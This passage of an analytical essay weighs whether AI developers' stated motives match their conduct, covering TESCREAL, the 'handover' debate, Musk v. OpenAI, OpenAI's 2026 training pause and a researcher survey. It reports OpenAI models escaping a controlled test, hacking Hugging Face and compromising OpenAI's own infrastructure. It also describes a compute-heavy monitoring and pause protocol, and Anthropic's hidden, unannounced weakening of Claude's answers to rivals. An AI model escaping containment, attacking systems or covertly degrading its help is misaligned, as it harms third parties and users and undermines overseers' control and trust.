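The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more specific history. In a 2024 paper they argued that a "bundle" of overlapping ideologies drives the race to build AGI. They named it TESCREAL, after its members:

- transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human biology;
- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian version of it from the 1990s;
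- singularitarianism, which looks forward to an intelligence explosion;
- cosmism, which hopes that humans or their successors will spread through space;
- rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky's writings;
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also hoped to create superior beings. Torres (2025) develops the comparison in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, using the example of the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated before saying yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Gebru and Torres think engineers should give up AGI and build systems with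 a defined purpose that people can test.

The history partly supports them. Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, credits it in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) with a role in starting the race to superintelligence. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Without these beliefs, the leading companies might have started later or with different people.

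But the bundle joins groups that want opposite things. Yudkowsky has been a transhumanist, a singularitarian and a rationalist for most of his adult life. He spent the first few years trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and now campaigns to prevent one. Membership of the bundle can't explain both, so something more specific must. In 2023, the transhumanist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out transhumanism's left-wing tradition.

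Torres acknowledges some of the disagreement in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), saying that many members reject AI as an heir and would rather become posthuman themselves, for instance by merging with machines. Torres regards both as ways to replace ordinary humanity. They are similar in that respect, but a person who wants to live for ever needs very different technology from one who is content to be wiped out. Torres also defines TESCREAL as "just a name" for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview. If so, saying that TESCREAL drives Silicon Valley explains very little unless we specify which of its beliefs are responsible.

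An idea's origin doesn't refute it either. Eugenicists contributed a good deal to statistics, but the t-test still works. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such movements, objects in the subtitle to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism. Origins are still good evidence about motives. But Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about why the first AGI companies began than about why the work continues, since an investor who bought Anthropic's shares in November, for example, needed only to expect a profit.

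### The argument over handing over

A few years ago, someone at Anthropic made a slide that summed up the future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide came out in litigation, and Mills (2026) cited it in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November 2026. Her sources said some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

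Handing over power to AI differs from succession because people would survive and might live very well. Its supporters often compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once cars drive more safely than people do, people should mostly stop driving, and that the same applies to other decisions. According to Mills, Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

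Rival leaders presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern, which he distinguished from letting it finish a task like designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he complains that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does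 not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less so for an economy. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagined that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. Setting pay for everyone, unlike setting it for one person, looks like government rather than a task. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from those remarks that he supports a handover.

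Everyone involved had a reason to sound pro-human, so public statements will understate whatever support there is for a handover. Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on the day of the dispute. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, but that is one observer's guess.

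Much of that support may be resignation, and people who are resigned to a successor can help build one without wanting it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, and that he feared extinction more. Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this outlook the "silent consensus" and said in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

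## Do developers' stated motives match what they do?

A company can say that it supports human control or hopes for cures without giving anything up. There is more reason to believe a stated motive when the company sacrifices money, speed or power to follow it, and less when the company chooses profit whenever the two conflict. Often the stated motive and profit don't conflict, and then the company's conduct is consistent with both.

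Let $M$ mean that the stated motive really guides the company, and $P$ that only profit does. Seeing the company act changes the odds between them:

$$\frac{\Pr(M \mid \text{act})}{\Pr(P \mid \text{act})} = \frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(P)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{act} \mid M)}{\Pr(\text{act} \mid P)}$$

Halting a profitable project can be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than publishing a noble mission statement. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If a sincere company has a 95% chance of publishing such a statement and an insincere one has a 90% chance, publishing it raises the odds of sincerity only to 1.06 to 1. If a sincere company would halt a profitable project 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, a halt would instead raise the odds to 3 to 1. These numbers are invented, and most real companies are motivated by both mission and profit, so in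 practice the question is which they sacrifice when the two conflict.

An expensive action is evidence of a developer's stated motive only if a company that cared only about profit wouldn't take it. A bank's spending on its vault fails this test, because a bank that cared only about profit would also spend a lot on one. The cost must also fall on the company itself, rather than on its rivals or customers.

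### OpenAI's founders and the money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. It is now a for-profit company worth almost $1 trillion, controlled by a nonprofit. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and the company in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charity. The lawsuit made public Brockman's journal and his notes of the founders' conversations, which he had not written for outsiders.

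Musk gave much less than OpenAI had hoped. At its launch, the nonprofit said he had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his donations at $38 million.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought AGI would need more money than donors would provide, and they discussed forming a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints notes of a September call in which Musk wanted OpenAI to become some kind of corporation but "not lose moral high ground". OpenAI adds that he demanded majority ownership and full control, and said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI chose these passages to damage Musk's case, though it quotes the notes at greater length than his court filing did.

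Brockman was also thinking about money. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in his journal, in a passage that *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates to September 2017. One proposal, never adopted, would have given Musk a bare majority of the new company, and Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever 11% each. Brockman had written that Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". He expected to do better without those terms, so his refusal of an 11% stake can't show whether he cared more about control or money.

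In November, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because if they started a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". He ranked a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third, so he would have accepted a nonprofit if it could raise the money. But in the same notes he estimated that OpenAI could need at most $150 million in 2018, and wrote that more money would not make it faster at that point. The need for billions was still a forecast, which later proved correct.

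In the notes, by contrast, Altman comes across as mainly wanting Brockman and Sutskever to be motivated, and as willing to accept whichever structure made them happy.

At the trial in 2026, Brockman agreed that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it. According to Local News Matters, he said that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer asked whether Brockman had given back the other $29 billion, and he conceded that he had not. In his defence, Brockman said that the nonprofit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

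Both men have a point, because the same decision made Brockman rich and funded the research. One way to separate the two motives is to look for parts of the deal that served only one. OpenAI had to offer investors a return, but it did not obviously have to give a co-founder $30 billion. It could argue that people like Brockman would otherwise have left to start a rival. But Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in 2025, so at least one founder was willing to stay without them.

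### The cap on profits

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. If an investor's $10 million grew to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. The promise was costly because it gave away the enormous profits that AGI might bring.

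In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Investors' returns no longer have a cap.

By the costly-action test, OpenAI moved away from its founding purpose most clearly when its nonprofit gave up its claim on the very largest profits, which the profit cap was meant to secure. OpenAI could reply that it needed the investors' money and that a quarter of the company is worth more than a claim on profits that might never come. Both may be true, but a company interested only in growth would make the same arguments.

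OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it had dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. We can infer little about its motives from this, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, and OpenAI may have backed down to avoid a fight it expected to lose.

### What the court decided

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's journal when she sent the case to trial, but the trial did not settle what the journal meant. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) emphasises that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

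Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)). The judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult. Within days, OpenAI was planning to file for a public share sale, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026).

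A ruling on the merits might not have settled the question of motive either. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that donors generally can't sue a charity for changing course, and that a charity may own a profitable business. Musk would have needed to show that somebody had deceived him when he gave the money. But Brockman could have wanted a billion dollars without deceiving anyone, or deceived Musk for the sake of the mission.

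Musk's motives are just as hard to judge. He asked for any damages, potentially more than $130 billion, to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which supports his claim that he was defending a charity. But he runs xAI, which would benefit if a court removed Altman and broke up OpenAI's new structure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk, said the rewards for reaching AGI first could make safety secondary. Under cross-examination, he agreed that this would also apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

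### How much did OpenAI's pause cost?

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the best-documented case of a developer slowing itself down. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's models broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that lets models run code during training, and later restored it with tighter limits.

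OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. The company also set up a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system raises a serious alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

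A second set of restrictions began on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Astra had to run in more secure environments, to which many teams had not yet moved their work. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

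These percentages also show how large each group was. If $A$ is the number of chips on Astra-class models before the restriction and $O$ the number on the others, then

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A \quad\Rightarrow\quad O \approx 2.9A$$

Out of every 100 chips, about 25 had been used for Astra-class models. That number fell to about 10, while the number used for everything else rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only 2%.

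The restriction therefore cost OpenAI much less than the 59% suggests. What it lost was mainly the difference in value between the Astra work and the work that replaced it. If teams reuse a fraction $r$ of the chips, and the new work is worth $v$ times as much per chip as the old, the share of the value lost is

$$1 - rv$$

With $r = 0.85$ and a guess of $v = 0.8$, the loss from the restriction is 32%, about a third of what OpenAI would have lost by leaving the chips idle. The loss is smaller if the other models were nearly as useful to OpenAI as Astra.

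July's pause probably set OpenAI back more, because training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their systems, but other research continued. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents nearly quadrupled between July and late August. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was restricting how it trained its newest model while using that model to speed up its research. It had released Astra by early September.

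A company that cared only about profit might also have paused in July. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own infrastructure and attacked another company, so continuing risked lawsuits and more break-ins. OpenAI's response in August is better evidence of caution, because it came after a warning sign but before anyone had reported harm from Astra's abilities. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public security failure, and a second would have been much worse for it. It also acted without its rivals, since Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

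OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the figures, even though they make its restrictions look weaker. It concluded that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", so discussions about slowing AI should cover what the chips will be used for instead. An OpenAI employee who helped release the data wrote that self-improvement would otherwise be visible only inside a few companies, and asked the other companies to publish their own data. A company that wanted to prove it would make sacrifices for safety could leave the chips idle next time, or commit them to safety research in advance.

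### Anthropic's warning before its share sale

Anthropic published its warning about self-improving AI on 4 June 2026, about a week after it filed confidential paperwork to sell shares. It had recently overtaken OpenAI to become the most valuable AI company, at $965 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that some observers suspected hype, because investors may be drawn to a product that could soon build its own successor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety concerns to promote regulation that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies.

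Jack Clark, who co-wrote the warning, gave a different reason in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. He said Anthropic had always found it best to give people "a sense of what's coming", and wanted lawmakers to understand the subject before they started hearing about it in earnest. He also said faster progress was especially promising for science and medicine, which would appeal to investors as well as patients.

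The timing is weak evidence for the marketing explanation. If Anthropic published one alarming post a month, on random days, one would have a 23% chance of appearing in the week after the filing. American securities law also restricts promotion before a share sale, so hype would have carried some legal risk. But the warning is also weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic supported a pause only if rivals stopped too, so it gave up little by doing so.

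In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. The new policy commits the company to being transparent and to matching rivals' safety efforts. Nolan notes that the change leaves Anthropic much less constrained by its own rules.

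The old promise was valuable because it would have bound Anthropic when stopping was most expensive, so giving it up counts against the company. But Kaplan's argument may be sincere, and this exposes a weakness in the test. Somebody who believes that a less careful company would take over the lead has a safety reason to do the profitable thing. Somebody who just wants the profit can do the same thing and make the same argument. Their conduct will differ only when stopping would clearly make the world safer even if nobody else stopped, and they may never agree on when that is.

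### The hidden limits on Claude

Five days after the warning, Anthropic tried to make Claude Fable 5 less helpful to rival developers. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic said that enforcing this through the model would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". If someone asked for help with the systems that train a large model, for example, Anthropic could alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version. Users couldn't see these limits, whereas Fable 5 switched openly to another model for dangerous requests about biology or hacking.

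The limits would also have done little harm to Anthropic, which expected them to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. They would mostly have harmed competitors, and customers who paid for help without knowing that Anthropic had weakened it. Keeping the limits secret plausibly served safety, because people find it harder to get around a limit they can't see, but a company that wanted only to hold back its competitors would have kept them secret for the same reason.

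Jeremy Howard proposed a version that would have required a large sacrifice from Anthropic. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could, so the leader could not use that model to pull further ahead. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down. He made the proposal to argue that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what its stated concern required. Willison quotes him as saying that Anthropic's policy would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November, adopts a small part of Howard's idea.

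The decision to drop the hidden limits is just as hard to interpret, because the objections came from AI researchers, who are Anthropic's customers and possible future employees. The company may have accepted that secretly weakening its answers was wrong, or it may have decided the policy was bad for business.

### What AI researchers expected

Some researchers had expected developers to guard their best research models. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such AI, and how governments should respond.

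Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what developers would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected them to keep it for themselves and only a fifth expected them to release it. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The interviewees brought up these reasons most often:

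| What the developer does | Reason | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model | To preserve a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Keeps the model | To save scarce computing power for its own research | 10 |
| Keeps the model | Security, or to stop the technology from spreading | 6 |
| Releases the model | Pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors | 10 |
| Releases the model | Government intervention | 7 |
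| Releases the model | Business model or a culture of openness | 6 |

Commercial reasons came up most often on both sides. A former employee of a frontier developer estimated that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, so selling access to that computing power could be a waste. A startup founder argued that the companies couldn't afford secrecy because they had to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Anthropic's hidden limits were a compromise of sorts, since the company would sell the model but withhold some of its help with frontier research.

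The largest division among interviewees was between those at companies and those at universities. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling which new ideas are good. One interviewee said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies thought they had seen more evidence, while sceptics thought the companies had a financial reason to exaggerate.

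Both could be right, and people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier developer. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues chose them partly through recommendations from other participants. One researcher devised the categories, and Claude, made by one of the companies, sorted some of the answers. The interviews also focused on what people expected of AI rather than why they did their jobs, so they reveal little about why a researcher who called automation an urgent risk was working on it.

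The participants also disagreed about red lines, limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. Almost all of them favoured more transparency, either instead of red lines or as well. Transparency is easier for an employee to support, since a company can usually publish figures and keep building.

### Founders, staff, investors and boards

Many people's decisions shape a company's conduct, so their motives are easiest to tell apart when they disagree. In November 2023, for example, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his leadership. Employees and investors objected, Microsoft helped with the negotiations, and he was back within five days.

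The three outside directors owned no shares in OpenAI, and two of them lost their seats, so profit is a poor explanation for what they did. Safety may not have been their motive either, because the complaints about Altman also included dishonesty and his treatment of staff. The investors' interest is clearer, since they could have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed.

The staff's motives are much harder to infer. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They may have trusted Altman or thought that the mission needed him, but the crisis also threatened their upcoming chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever's actions that week are conflicting evidence too, because he helped to remove Altman and then signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

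Twelve former employees later took the other side, telling the court in Musk's case in April 2025 that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. They had less to lose than current staff, who would have been criticising their employer. Current staff who kept quiet may have disagreed with them, or agreed but wanted to keep their jobs.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not force anyone to choose sides so openly. The deal removed the cap on investors' returns and met the year-end deadline after which SoftBank could have reduced its investment. Staff got ordinary shares, the nonprofit got a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and Altman got a company that could raise more money. Since each group gained something, we can't tell from their support for the deal which of them would have accepted less for the sake of the mission.
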